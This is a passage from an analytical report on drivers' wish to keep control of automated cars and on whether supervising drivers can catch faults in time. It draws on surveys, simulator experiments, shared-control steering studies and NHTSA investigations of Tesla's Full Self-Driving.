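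Some preference for control remains after researchers account for beliefs, which is the best reply to the sceptic. Owens and colleagues compared people's bets with their own estimates, and in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, principals didn't need to predict what the agent would do. Uncertainty about the partner is harder to rule out as an explanation. When Owens and colleagues gave people the most information about their partners, the excess of bets on themselves fell to just 0.4 percentage points. Yet the average premium they calculated for each individual was higher than in the other groups, so the two measures conflict on whether better information weakens the preference.

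Experience does not seem to remove the wish for control, though the evidence is less clear-cut. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), 116 people played a cooking game with three versions of an AI partner, one of which let them set its behaviour. A statistical model that accounted for their scores predicted that most would choose this version for another game. But participants also judged this version more effective and could adjust it to suit themselves, so neither the second premise nor the third is secure.

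When betting, people paid for control mainly when the alternatives were about equally good, and rarely when one was clearly better. If the same is true of cars, a preference for control could decide between two that drive about equally well but would seldom outweigh a large difference in safety. However, small sums of money are a weak guide to how people weigh the risk of a crash, and some people may want control most when the danger is greatest.

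## What studies of drivers find about keeping control

People in betting experiments give up a little money to keep control, but drivers have more at stake. They risk injury, many enjoy driving, and most have years of practice. Researchers have mostly studied drivers' wish for control by asking about it, in surveys or after a simulator drive. A few experiments let drivers decide whether to hand over the driving. To show that drivers prefer control to performance, a study would have to offer them a choice and let them know how well the car drives with and without their input.

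### What people say they want

In 2016, Brandon Schoettle and Michael Sivak asked 618 American motorists how much automation they wanted. About 46 per cent preferred a car that never drives itself, according to the University of Michigan's *Vehicle automation*. Nearly 39 per cent preferred a partially self-driving car that needs only occasional control by the driver, and just under 16 per cent preferred a completely self-driving one. Even in a completely self-driving car, 95 per cent wanted a steering wheel and pedals so that they could take control when they liked. Only 5 per cent did not, so at least two thirds of those who preferred complete self-driving must have wanted a way to override it.

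This suggests that many more people want to be able to intervene than want to drive, but it doesn't show why they want to be able to intervene. Schoettle and Sivak defined the three kinds of car by who controls them, not by how well they drive, so some respondents may have wanted a brake pedal because they expected the car to make mistakes. About two thirds were moderately or very concerned about riding in a completely self-driving car.

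Newer surveys focus more on trust and comfort than on control. Kelley Blue Book's *Survey* reports that 13 per cent of the 888 adults surveyed by the American motoring organisation AAA in 2025 would trust a self-driving car. The figure was 9 per cent in 2024 and 15 per cent in 2022, so opinion has barely moved, given a margin of error of 4.4 points. Puma reports in *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* that six in ten drivers were afraid to ride in such a car. Broderick's *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* described Americans in October 2026 as perhaps warming to self-driving cars, though many still weren't ready to give up control completely.

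eDriving's *13% of US drivers would trust riding in self-driving vehicles* reports that 64 per cent of drivers in the AAA survey definitely or probably wanted automatic emergency braking, which brakes on its own when the driver has failed to. Many people who distrust self-driving cars would therefore still let a machine act for them in an emergency, which fits poorly with a general dislike of giving up control.

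Discomfort with driverless cars can also have little to do with control. In November 2026, Britons were the most wary of the eight nations in YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars*, with 73 per cent uneasy about driverless cars. But *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026) reports that they feared job losses most. Most people in YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* were also uncomfortable with the cars, yet tended to believe that they would one day be as safe as cars with human drivers. Someone who prefers control might well give both answers, but so might someone who thinks the cars aren't safe yet.

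In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, whose title quotes a participant, Tanevska, Winkle and Castellano (2025) asked 206 licensed drivers to imagine sitting in the driver's seat of an autonomous car. In one scenario, another car merges dangerously on a busy motorway. In the other, their own car slows to 20 km/h on an empty suburban street for no visible reason, and then a school comes into view. At three points in each scenario, participants chose what to do, from taking over to checking their phone. Their answers gave a score for how much autonomy they allowed the car.

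Only 14 of the 206 added comments, including the one in the title. Several were about performance. One person would take over for now, but would let the car "do its thing" after testing it enough to trust it. Another felt safe in the car but preferred "to handle the situation by myself", which is closer to a preference for control.

People who trusted the car more in the motorway scenario also tended to trust it more in the school scenario (correlation 0.58). But how much autonomy they allowed it in one scenario did not predict how much they allowed it in the other (−0.002). If some people generally like to keep control and others don't, those who kept control on the motorway should have been more likely to keep it near the school. The result suggests that the wish to take over depends more on the situation than on the person, though each autonomy score averages only three imagined decisions,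 which may be too few to reveal a weak tendency.

People also want control over things in a car that have nothing to do with driving. Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 people, nearly all of them in Germany, about 14 functions that a car's built-in assistant could perform. For each, participants chose how much the assistant should do by itself. At level 0 the user acts without help, and at level 1 the assistant makes suggestions. At level 2 it acts if the user approves, at level 3 it acts unless the user objects, and at level 4 it simply acts. Some of the averages were:

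| Function | Average preferred level |
|---|---|
| Give a weather update | 2.77 |
| Adapt the ambient lighting | 2.48 |
| Select a parking space | 1.71 |
| Adjust the temperature | 1.66 |
| Adjust the seat | 1.58 |
| Overtake the vehicle ahead | 1.48 |
| Start a film | 0.53 |

The average score for overtaking lies between wanting a suggestion and wanting to approve the manoeuvre first. If fear of a crash were the main reason for wanting control, overtaking should score far lower than adjusting the seat, but it scored only 0.1 lower. The low score for films probably reflects taste, since an assistant can hardly know whether someone wants to watch one. Participants rated the functions without context, and only a few of the 14 involve driving. The survey therefore shows that people want a say in what their car does, but it does not show that they would accept worse driving to have it.

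### How control feels during a drive

Many people who answer surveys have never used the cars in question. Simulator studies let them experience one first, and can vary how the driver and the automation share the wheel. In haptic shared control, both turn it at the same time, and the driver feels the automation's steering as a force in their hands. If $T_h$ is the driver's torque, or turning force, and $T_a$ the automation's, then in simplified form the torque on the wheel is

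$$T = T_h + g\,T_a .$$

Under haptic shared control, $g$ stays constant. The driver can let the automation turn the wheel, or push harder than it does to steer differently. Under traded control, $g$ drops to zero when the driver takes over, so the automation no longer resists the driver's steering.

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, compared the two kinds of control with 24 drivers, all students or researchers, who wore virtual reality headsets. The car kept to 50 km/h and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a country road. On every drive, the automation followed a recorded path that led towards a motorcycle, and participants had to steer away to prevent a collision. Each person drove four times with each kind of control. Under traded control, drivers took over by applying a torque of at least 0.2 newton-metres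 on the steering wheel, and the automation began to take back control once they had applied less than that for a second.

Participants rated haptic shared control higher than the other mode for giving them sufficient control. In their comments, some liked having continuous access to the wheel, and several said the abrupt changes of control in the other mode made them readapt. But in either mode, some felt that the car was taking control away from them when forces worked against their intentions. One person felt less responsible under haptic shared control after feeling forced into certain moves.

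The automation made the same mistake in both modes, but under haptic shared control participants responded 1.33 standard deviations sooner and kept a margin from the motorcycle that was 0.35 standard deviations larger. They may have felt more in control because they avoided the motorcycle more comfortably. The response times are also not strictly comparable. For haptic shared control, George and colleagues timed the response from when the driver's force began to oppose the automation's, and for traded control, from when the automation lost its authority.

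Feeling in control was also a poor guide to how well people drove. People who reacted later felt more in control ($p = 0.014$), the opposite of what George and colleagues had expected. This may be because a late reaction requires a larger correction, which feels more like controlling the car.

They also measured conflict by multiplying the driver's torque by the automation's whenever the two opposed each other. If the driver pushes left with 1.0 newton-metres and the automation pushes right with 0.5, the conflict is 0.5. The more conflict during a drive, the less participants felt that the car understood their intentions, although the automation always followed a fixed path and never adapted to anyone. Engineers may therefore be able to make drivers feel understood by tuning the forces on the wheel, without giving them more influence over where the car goes.

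A driver can feel in control even while the car does part of the driving. In *Deceleration Assistance Mitigated the Trade-off Between Sense of Agency and Driving Performance*, Wen, Yun and colleagues (2021) had 19 young men drive in a simulator at about 60 km/h. On each of 40 drives, another car cut in and abruptly slowed down. On half of them, the participant's car started braking a tenth of a second later, about 0.6 seconds (ten metres at that speed) before a typical driver would have reached the pedal.

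Nobody told the participants about the braking assistance. They rated their control over the car's speed above 5.1 out of 7 on average in every condition, with no detectable difference between drives with and without assistance ($p = 0.89$). With assistance, they kept a steadier speed after braking and rated their own driving higher, but they did not keep a significantly steadier distance to the other car. Wen and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a loss of agency as large as one they had found in an earlier study, so the experiment could have missed a smaller loss.

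Automation usually weakens the sense of agency. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, describes an experiment in which people changed a simulated aircraft's course to avoid conflicts. As the researchers automated more of the procedure, participants judged the interval between pressing a key and seeing the result to be longer. People tend to perceive this interval as shorter when they feel they caused the result, so the longer estimates suggest a weaker sense of agency.

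The braking assistance may have avoided this effect because it did what the drivers were about to do. *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015) provides some support for this from a simpler task, in which people used two keys to steer a moving dot into a square. When the computer ignored their wrong key presses, they performed better and felt more in control than when it carried out every command.

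So people can lose some control without feeling that they have, if things go the way they intended. But the drivers in the braking experiment didn't know the car was helping, so the result doesn't show whether they would have accepted the help. Someone who values the power to decide might object after learning about the help, even if every drive had felt fine.

In *Handing Over the Keys*, Linehan, Murphy and colleagues (2019) made the loss of control obvious to drivers. Their 12 participants sat in a full-size Volkswagen surrounded by screens. During a 12-minute drive, the car took control nine times in response to hazards, such as a pedestrian crossing the road. Each time, a tone sounded and the wheel and pedals stopped working for 5 to 30 seconds while the car avoided the accident.

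In interviews afterwards, nearly all participants expressed annoyance, frustration or unease. Many wanted to know why the car had taken over and how much danger there had been. One, who had seen no danger, wondered "what did I miss here". Another was relieved when the car saved a pedestrian, and most participants didn't mind losing control when they had reacted too slowly. The researchers conclude that people would generally accept such a system if it proved much safer.

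A minority, however, did not want the system regardless of how well it worked. One could see the safety benefits and thought that "everyone should have it, just not me". This sounds like a preference for control, although the same person also claimed to be "100%" in favour of having the system and talked about loving to drive. Another saw no real disadvantages but still didn't like it, complained of not knowing why the car had once taken over, and insisted on being able to manage without it.

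The experiment's design gave participants some reason to resent the takeovers. The car took over at the same nine points however well they were driving, so it may sometimes have interrupted someone who was already dealing with the hazard. Participants also had to avoid similar hazards by themselves on another drive. The interviews are good evidence that people dislike having their controls switched off without explanation, but they can't show how many drivers would refuse a car they knew to be safer.

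### When drivers can choose

When drivers can choose, many hand over the driving. Ansar, Alsaleh and Farooq (2023), in *Driver Heterogeneity in Willingness to Give Control to Conditional Automation*, tested 68 people, most of them students, in a virtual reality simulator of a level 3 car. Participants could switch to automated driving during runs of about five minutes. They did so in 129 of 172 runs and drove manually throughout the other 43.

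The drivers handed over control in 82 per cent of runs when they had a side task, such as reading a virtual newspaper or playing a maze game on a virtual phone, compared with 68 per cent when they had none. They did so in all 19 runs with a side task on a clear night, but in only five of the ten runs with no side task by day, in rain and light traffic.

These people may value control, but evidently not enough to give up a few minutes of reading or play for it. A small preference for control could explain why they drove manually more often when they had nothing else to do, but so could boredom, since driving the simulator kept them occupied. The 43 manual runs may also reflect distrust of the automation. Ansar and colleagues analysed whether people used the automation and for how long, but did not test whether people who knew that it drove better would still refuse it.

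The experimenters also grouped participants by whether they tend to see events in their lives as under their own control or as the result of outside forces. Some researchers had expected the first group to be more reluctant to use automated driving. In this experiment, members of the first group differed more from one another than members of the second did, so a general belief in one's own control doesn't necessarily mean a preference for driving manually.

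Drivers give up little control to a level 3 car, because they stay in the driver's seat and may have to drive again later. People who try an automated car in a laboratory may also switch it on out of curiosity. Robotaxi passengers on public roads give up much more control, since they can choose where to go but can't steer or brake. Robotaxis were already carrying passengers in several major cities in 2025, as eDriving notes, so some people will ride in a car they can't correct.

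Using a robotaxi doesn't show that someone would give up control of their own car, though. Passengers in ordinary taxis can't steer or brake either, so they give up almost no control by switching to a robotaxi. For the same reason, refusing to ride in one is weak evidence of a wish for control. In the AAA survey, 53 per cent of drivers would not choose to ride in a robotaxi. Those who are happy to take a taxi with a human driver must object to something other than being a passenger.

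### The closest test so far

*Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* (Avgousti, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, comes closest to comparing a car that people can override with one that they can't. In virtual reality, 36 people rode in a car that followed recorded paths around obstacles. On the first ride, which lasted five minutes, they could not influence the car. On the second, also five minutes long, they had two buttons. One made the car more cautious, and the other made it stop instead of continuing, or continue instead of stopping. Each effect lasted seven seconds. On the third ride, which lasted ten minutes, they still had the buttons, and the car also explained its actions, in text for half of the participants and by voice for the rest.

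The car was programmed to behave the same way whether or not people had buttons, and it could get past every obstacle by itself, so the buttons gave it no advantage in performance. Avgousti intended interventions to be unnecessary, and pressing the buttons too often on the second ride could cause a minor collision.

Participants then ranked the rides by comfort. Twenty-four found the ride with buttons more comfortable than the one without, and the other 12 found it less comfortable. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in fifteen. Adding explanations made a bigger difference. Of the 36 participants, 32 ranked the ride with buttons and explanations above the ride with buttons alone. But everyone took the three rides in the same order, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the simulator.

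On the last ride, participants pressed the buttons about seven times on average. They may have thought they were helping, since nobody showed them how the car's driving compared with and without their input. They also had some reason for concern, because the simulated car ignored traffic lights and speed limit signs. Those who spoke positively about the buttons trusted the car more than the others (5.03 against 4.35 out of 7, $p = 0.047$). People who already trusted the car may have been more positive about everything, so this doesn't show that the buttons increased their trust.

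Even without these problems, a comfort ranking would not show what people are willing to give up to keep control. No published experiment appears to have let drivers choose between a car they can correct and one that drives better but can't be corrected. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run in a simulator. Participants would use both cars several times, see how many errors each made and how many their own corrections caused or prevented, and then choose one car for the remaining drives.

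Suppose participants earn €10 a drive and lose €2 for every error. If the correctable car averages two errors and the other car averages one, choosing the correctable car costs €2 a drive. Researchers could vary the difference in errors to find the point at which each person switches, which would measure their control premium. Both cars would need the same driving style. Participants would still be risking money and not their safety, but the task would at least involve driving.

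Until someone runs such an experiment, the claim that drivers prefer control to performance remains unproven. There is good evidence for the weaker claim that many drivers want to be able to step in, and that many dislike a car that takes over without explanation. Some say they would feel this way however well the car drove, but nobody has tested whether they would act on it. The simulator results also suggest that drivers can want control and still let the car do most of the driving. They handed over readily when they had something else to do, and they felt in control when the car did what they had intended.

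## Whether a supervising driver can correct the car in time

Many drivers want to be able to step in, and because no car drives perfectly, they should be able to prevent some crashes by doing so. To prevent a crash, the driver must notice a fault early enough, know whether they or the car is in control, and then act better than the car would have.

Good odds on each of these can still produce a mediocre result. Suppose a driver notices 90 per cent of dangerous faults, has enough time in 90 per cent of those cases, and does equally well on the other two conditions. The driver then corrects $0.9^4$, or about 66 per cent, of the faults. Drivers can also cause a crash by taking over when nothing is wrong. Let $f$ be the number of faults per million kilometres that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in, $q$ the share of them that the driver corrects, and $h$ the number of crashes that the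 driver's own takeovers cause over the same distance. Supervision prevents crashes overall only if

$$fq>h .$$

With $f=10$, $q=0.66$ and $h=1$, the driver prevents 6.6 crashes and causes one. If the car improves until $f=1$, and the driver pays less attention and corrects only half of its faults ($q=0.5$), the driver prevents 0.5 crashes. The car would then be safer without the driver, unless $h$ has also fallen below 0.5. These numbers are invented, and no published study appears to have measured all three quantities on real roads. But there is evidence about each thing the driver has to do.

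### Noticing the fault

Vigilance, the ability to keep watching for something that rarely happens, is harder to maintain as automation improves. Guy Mangiamele, who directs a company that tests new cars, says in Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* that Tesla's system might go 500 or 1,000 miles before it gets something wrong. Someone who drives 30 miles a day could wait a month for the next mistake. In the simulator study by Mok and colleagues, some people closed their eyes within a single drive when the car gave them nothing to correct.

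*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) cites several studies in which drivers paid less attention as they got used to partial automation, while texting and other distractions increased. Mueller works at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers.

Drivers who are watching the road don't always avoid an obstacle. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Participants supervised a highly reliable automated car for 30 minutes as it followed another vehicle. The vehicle ahead then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag in the way. Of 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the object while looking straight at it.

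Some of the drivers had received reminders to supervise, which kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibilities prevented these crashes. Victor and colleagues conclude that the drivers saw the object but didn't understand that they needed to act. The crash rate on a real road could be lower, because people on a test track may assume that nobody would let them hit anything dangerous, and a garbage bag rarely warrants an emergency stop. Still, half an hour of good driving by the car was enough to make some people wait for it to deal with an obstacle they could see.

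### How far the car travels in the meantime

A driver who understands the danger still needs time to take control. *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of earlier research that put the average takeover time at 2.5 to 3 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels 69 to 83 metres in that time. Drivers in earlier studies responded adequately when they had 5 seconds, during which a car at the same speed travels 139 metres.

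Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h when a stationary car comes into view 80 metres ahead. Braking to a stop takes 48 metres at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road. A driver who starts braking after one second stops with 4 metres to spare. A driver who starts after 2.5 seconds has 11 metres left and hits the stationary car at about 88 km/h.

Most research on takeovers concerns systems that hand over control when they reach their limits. A level 2 car may make a mistake without warning, so its driver also has to detect the fault. Average takeover times may therefore underestimate how long that driver needs.

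A supervising driver has more room to correct the car when it is moving slowly. In August 2026 the motoring journalist Lei Xing was supervising a Tesla that approached a railway crossing at 9 mph while the lights flashed and a train sounded its horn. In *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, Lambert (2026) reports from the dashcam video that the car slowed but then tried to cross, and that Lei braked. At 9 mph, a car travels 10 metres in 2.5 seconds.

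### Knowing who is driving

Mode confusion means that the driver is mistaken about what the automation is doing. A driver who thinks lane centring is off may be startled when the wheel moves. Wrongly thinking it is on is more dangerous, because the car may then have nobody driving it.

In August 2026, Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, described a crash that happened when he wrongly assumed Tesla's Full Self-Driving was on. According to Carscoops, he had used the system for years. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car veered into oncoming traffic. He broke several bones. The system was off, so there was no automated driving to correct, but years of using it had made looking away seem safe.

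Mueller and colleagues found that owners often misunderstand when their systems are on. They surveyed 1,260 American owners of Tesla, General Motors, Ford and Nissan cars with level 2 systems. The owners watched a video of a driver steering from one side of the lane to the other, and most people in every group said their own car's lane centring would stay on. The Ford and Nissan systems did stay on, but steering switched off lane centring in the Tesla and General Motors cars. The General Motors system came back on only after the driver had returned to the middle of the lane.

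A Tesla owner with this belief might steer away from a lorry, relax their grip, and expect the car to hold its new position. The survey doesn't show how often that happens, but it found that these systems confuse even regular users. For example, 45 per cent of the Tesla owners thought they could drive hands-free for 30 seconds or longer, although their system required hands on the wheel.

### Acting better than the car

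Even a driver who takes over in time may choose badly. Zhang and colleagues measured how time pressure affects drivers' choices. They first asked 315 people to rate how good or bad outcomes such as avoiding a collision or taking a longer route would be. In a simulator, 54 other people then heard the car describe a situation and suggest what to do, and pressed a key to accept or reject the suggestion. This second group knew that the car was right 90 per cent of the time.

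The researchers scored each choice by its expected value. If following a suggestion is worth 8 when the car is right and −10 when it is wrong, following it scores $0.9\times8-0.1\times10=6.2$. They then compared people's scores with the best possible score:

| Time to decide | Distance at 100 km/h | Shortfall from the best possible score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 14 m | 49% |
| 1.5 seconds | 42 m | 38% |
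| 2.5 seconds | 69 m | 24% |

In a separate experiment without a time limit, people took 3.5 seconds on average and fell 15 per cent short. People under time pressure used simpler rules. They followed the car's advice more often when a collision was possible, and chose the cautious option more often when deciding whether to overtake. One explained, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear."

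Participants only pressed keys, so the experiment didn't test how well they would have steered. The scores also measure what people value, not whether the car crashed, and some of the shortfall came from too much caution. But an unnecessary swerve or stop can be dangerous on a busy road, and some drivers step in even when they expect the car to handle the situation, like the Tesla user who braked before reaching queues of traffic.

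Whether drivers have their hands on the wheel before a takeover can affect how well they carry it out. Mueller and colleagues cite research in which drivers steered sooner and made smaller adjustments if their hands were already on the wheel. Hands-free drivers tended to drift further from the middle of the lane when they intervened. None of these studies measured how many crashes takeovers cause.

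### Keeping the driver involved

If drivers react better with their hands on the wheel, one remedy is to give them a reason to keep holding it. Cooperative steering, a form of shared control, keeps lane centring on while the driver steers within the lane, as in the Ford and Nissan cars. In the experiment by George and colleagues described earlier, drivers who shared control in a similar way steered away from a motorcycle sooner than drivers who had to take over completely.

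Mueller and colleagues tested whether owners of cooperative systems are more willing to get involved in the driving. They showed all the owners videos of their own make of car on a motorway and asked what they would do. In one scene, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was close to the lane line. In another, the pickup and trailer first veered in and out of their lane. Owners of cooperative systems were 26 and 29 per cent more likely than other owners to say they would steer to one side in these scenes, and 40 and 48 per cent less likely to say they would drive hands-free. On an empty road, they were about as likely as other owners to say they would drive hands-free.

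The 48 per cent figure makes the difference sound larger than it is. In the scene with the veering trailer, roughly 10 per cent of owners of non-cooperative systems said they would have had no hands on the wheel, compared with about 5 per cent of other owners. These answers are also stated intentions, and the owners had chosen different cars. Most owners didn't know whether their system was cooperative, so any effect probably comes from how the wheel feels rather than from understanding the design.

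Cooperative steering also didn't make everyone cautious. With the automation on, only 6 to 13 per cent of each group would have braked and stayed behind the veering trailer, compared with 11 to 19 per cent without it.

### Monitoring the driver

Carmakers can also check whether the driver is paying attention. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, an IIHS news release, describes a study of 14 people who had never used partial automation and drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles.

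About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough for the sensor to detect. This kind of sensor measures force on the wheel, so a driver can avoid a warning by tugging the wheel occasionally, even without watching the road. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes would be harder to fool, but it would not have flagged the drivers who hit an object in the test-track experiments, because they were looking at it.

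Zhang and colleagues tried warning people only when they were likely to choose badly. Eight people heard three beeps before the kinds of decision that people in the earlier experiments had often got wrong. They achieved 79 per cent of the best possible score, compared with 41 per cent when the beeps came before every decision and 29 per cent with no beeps. The result suggests that constant warnings help much less, but eight people are too few to show how large the difference is.

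### Explaining what the car is responding to

Drivers might also supervise better if they knew why the car was doing something. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues tested this on a real car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), using a method called the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net). A version of the work appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

The car's planner had learned from 80 hours of human driving. It proposes several paths, summarises each path and its surroundings as a list of numbers $z_i$, and uses these to score how human-like the path is. CW-Net adds a step in between:

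$$r_i=R\big(C(z_i)\big).$$

$C$ turns the numbers into probabilities for named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and $R$ computes the score $r_i$ from those probabilities alone. The car follows the path with the highest score, so the concepts on the driver's screen did influence its choice. In simulation, adding CW-Net changed driving performance by less than 1 per cent.

An experienced safety driver then tested the car on a closed course. In one place, it kept stopping beside a traffic cone, which the driver assumed was the cause. The screen showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no vehicle, and the car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. In another place, the driver thought the car wouldn't move because of a passenger pick-up zone, but the screen indicated that parked vehicles nearby were the cause. The car set off once the driver had moved it away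 from them.

In the case most useful for safety, the car stopped for a cyclist every time, but the probability of "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The driver noticed the low probability and began to switch on the automation at lower speeds. Kenny and colleagues later found that the planner had been ignoring the cyclist and choosing paths that would have led to a collision. Nobody could have discovered this fault by watching the car drive, because a separate, rule-based safety system had been stopping it.

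In an online study, 120 people followed the same three situations. Half saw CW-Net's explanations and half saw generic ones. All of them rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Agreement averaged 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 with the generic ones ($p<0.001$).

The explanations can be confusing because the planner's concepts are often wrong. On test data, only 23 per cent of the concepts that CW-Net detected were actually present, though it detected 77 per cent of those that were. The road tests involved one professional driver, with an engineer and a researcher in the car, and didn't measure whether the driver took over sooner. They took place on a closed course, but *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), an account by one of the researchers at the self-driving company Motional, mentions later tests on public roads around Las Vegas.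 The evidence so far is that explanations help people know when to be careful, but a driver with two seconds to react has little time to read percentages.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in late 2026

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a level 2 system, is the largest real-world test of driver supervision. The US regulator NHTSA has been investigating whether drivers can supervise it in practice.

In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars, after reports that FSD had run red lights and entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 people injured and no deaths. Six of the crashes happened after a car entered a junction on a red light, and in at least some cases the car seems to have stopped properly before setting off again. A driver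 who has just seen the car stop has little reason to expect it to run the light. Some of the lane changes into oncoming traffic apparently came "with little notice to a driver or opportunity to intervene". NHTSA is therefore examining whether drivers had enough time to respond and whether FSD broke the law.

Another investigation concerns glare, fog and airborne dust, which can blind the cameras FSD relies on. It covers about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In March 2026 NHTSA moved the investigation to a more advanced stage, which typically precedes a potential recall, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). NHTSA also planned to examine six more incidents.

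NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes the agency had reviewed, FSD failed to detect that its cameras could no longer see properly, or didn't warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's own analysis found that a later update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. In July, NHTSA told Tesla in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) that the drivers may not have known that FSD was impaired, or that they were responsible for stepping in. If so, they failed to notice the fault and perhaps misunderstood their role, and they also had too little time to react.

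News outlets reported further deaths in 2026, but these cases are harder to interpret. In June, TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) covered a crash that killed a resident. The driver told sheriff's deputies that he had been using driver assistance, which is weaker evidence than a record from the car. Two later reports, Lambert's *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (2026) and *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (2026), cite Tesla's own data as evidence that driver assistance was on. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) added three cases from federal filings.

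*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that stopped in motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla's filings confirm that each car was stationary and had a driver assistance system on. But in the public versions, Tesla blacked out the account of the crash and the software version as confidential business information, so outsiders can't tell why the cars stopped or whether the drivers tried to move them.

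### What the crash figures can show

These records show that supervision sometimes fails, and NHTSA's findings on late warnings help explain why. The records can't show how often it fails, because they leave out faults that drivers corrected in time to prevent a crash. Nine crashes could mean that drivers corrected one of ten dangerous faults, or 8,991 of 9,000.

The figures don't show whether FSD is safer than ordinary driving either. Calculating a crash rate requires mileage as well as a crash count, and in its July letter NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage with FSD, with Autopilot and with manual driving. Even with those figures, a fair comparison would have to account for differences in roads, weather and drivers. The crash count is also uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data had prevented it from identifying all crashes uniformly, and the agency believes this may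 have led to under-reporting.

A report that the system was on can also cover very different events. In the visibility investigation, NHTSA asks about any crash in which FSD was on at some point in the 15 seconds beforehand. A car at 100 km/h travels more than 400 metres in that time. These crashes include those where nobody intervened, the driver took over too late, or the takeover made things worse. Investigators need the car's detailed recordings to tell these cases apart.

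These limits also affect what a car can learn from its driver. Kelly and colleagues warn about using HG-DAgger where people can't react quickly, which includes cases where the car swerves into oncoming traffic without warning. A takeover log will contain many examples of faults that develop slowly and visibly, such as drifting or hesitating at a junction, but few good corrections of sudden faults. It will contain no corrections of faults that a backup system hides from the driver, as in the cyclist case.

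## Whether learning from corrections makes the car safer

Engineers hope that a car retrained on its drivers' corrections will need fewer of them. But a drop in interventions does not necessarily mean the car has become safer, because drivers often intervene when there is no danger and sometimes fail to intervene in dangerous situations.

### When fewer interventions mean more risk

Let $f$ again be the number of faults that would end in a crash if nobody stepped in, and $q$ the share of them that drivers correct. Let $v$ be the number of all other interventions, such as speeding up a car that is too slow for the driver's taste. Leaving aside crashes that takeovers cause, drivers intervene $v+fq$ times and have $f(1-q)$ crashes. The figures in this table are invented and cover 10 million kilometres:

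| What changes | $v$ | $f$ | $q$ | Interventions | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 9,910 | 100 | 90% | 10,000 | 10 |
| Drivers grow complacent | 6,950 | 100 | 50% | 7,000 | 50 |
| The car learns to speed | 4,910 | 150 | 80% | 5,030 | 30 |
| The car makes half as many dangerous faults | 9,910 | 50 | 90% | 9,955 | 5 |

Complacent drivers let small annoyances and half of the dangerous faults pass, so interventions fall by 30 per cent while crashes increase fivefold. If the car learns to speed, drivers stop pressing the accelerator, but its faults become more dangerous and leave less time to react, so interventions halve and crashes triple. In the last row, the car is safer, but the intervention rate falls by less than half a per cent because dangerous faults caused only a small share of interventions.

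In the Porsche simulator study, drivers intervened much less with the adaptive controller, but the controller could learn to exceed the speed limit. Schwager and colleagues measured satisfaction and interventions, so we don't know whether risk also rose.

The problem gets worse if engineers train the car to avoid interventions, as RLIF does. Training then rewards any behavior that doesn't prompt the driver to take over. In an extreme case, HACO tested a constant penalty for takeovers, and the car learned not to move.

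The intervention rate is more informative if attentive drivers supervise both versions of the car on the same roads and engineers count only the interventions that safety required. The replay test in the bus study by Yang and colleagues could help identify these interventions, since it finds takeovers after which the policy would have failed. The test can't find faults that no driver noticed, so engineers would also have to search all the recorded driving, including stretches without interventions, for collisions and near misses.

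### Drivers' wishes against the law and other people

Takeover data includes corrections from drivers who find the car too slow but not from pedestrians who find it too fast, because only people inside the car can correct it.

A car's speed can determine whether it hits someone. Suppose a child steps into the road 12.7 metres ahead, and the car starts braking after one second, slowing at 8 metres per second squared. From 30 km/h, it stops just before reaching the child. From 44 km/h, it travels 12.2 metres before braking and hits the child at about 43 km/h.

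Tesla has had to withdraw a feature that let cars break a traffic rule for convenience. An early version of FSD could roll through all-way stops, junctions where every driver must stop, at up to 5.6 mph. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the car did this only if the owner had enabled the feature and six other conditions were met. Two of these were that the car detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, and that every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

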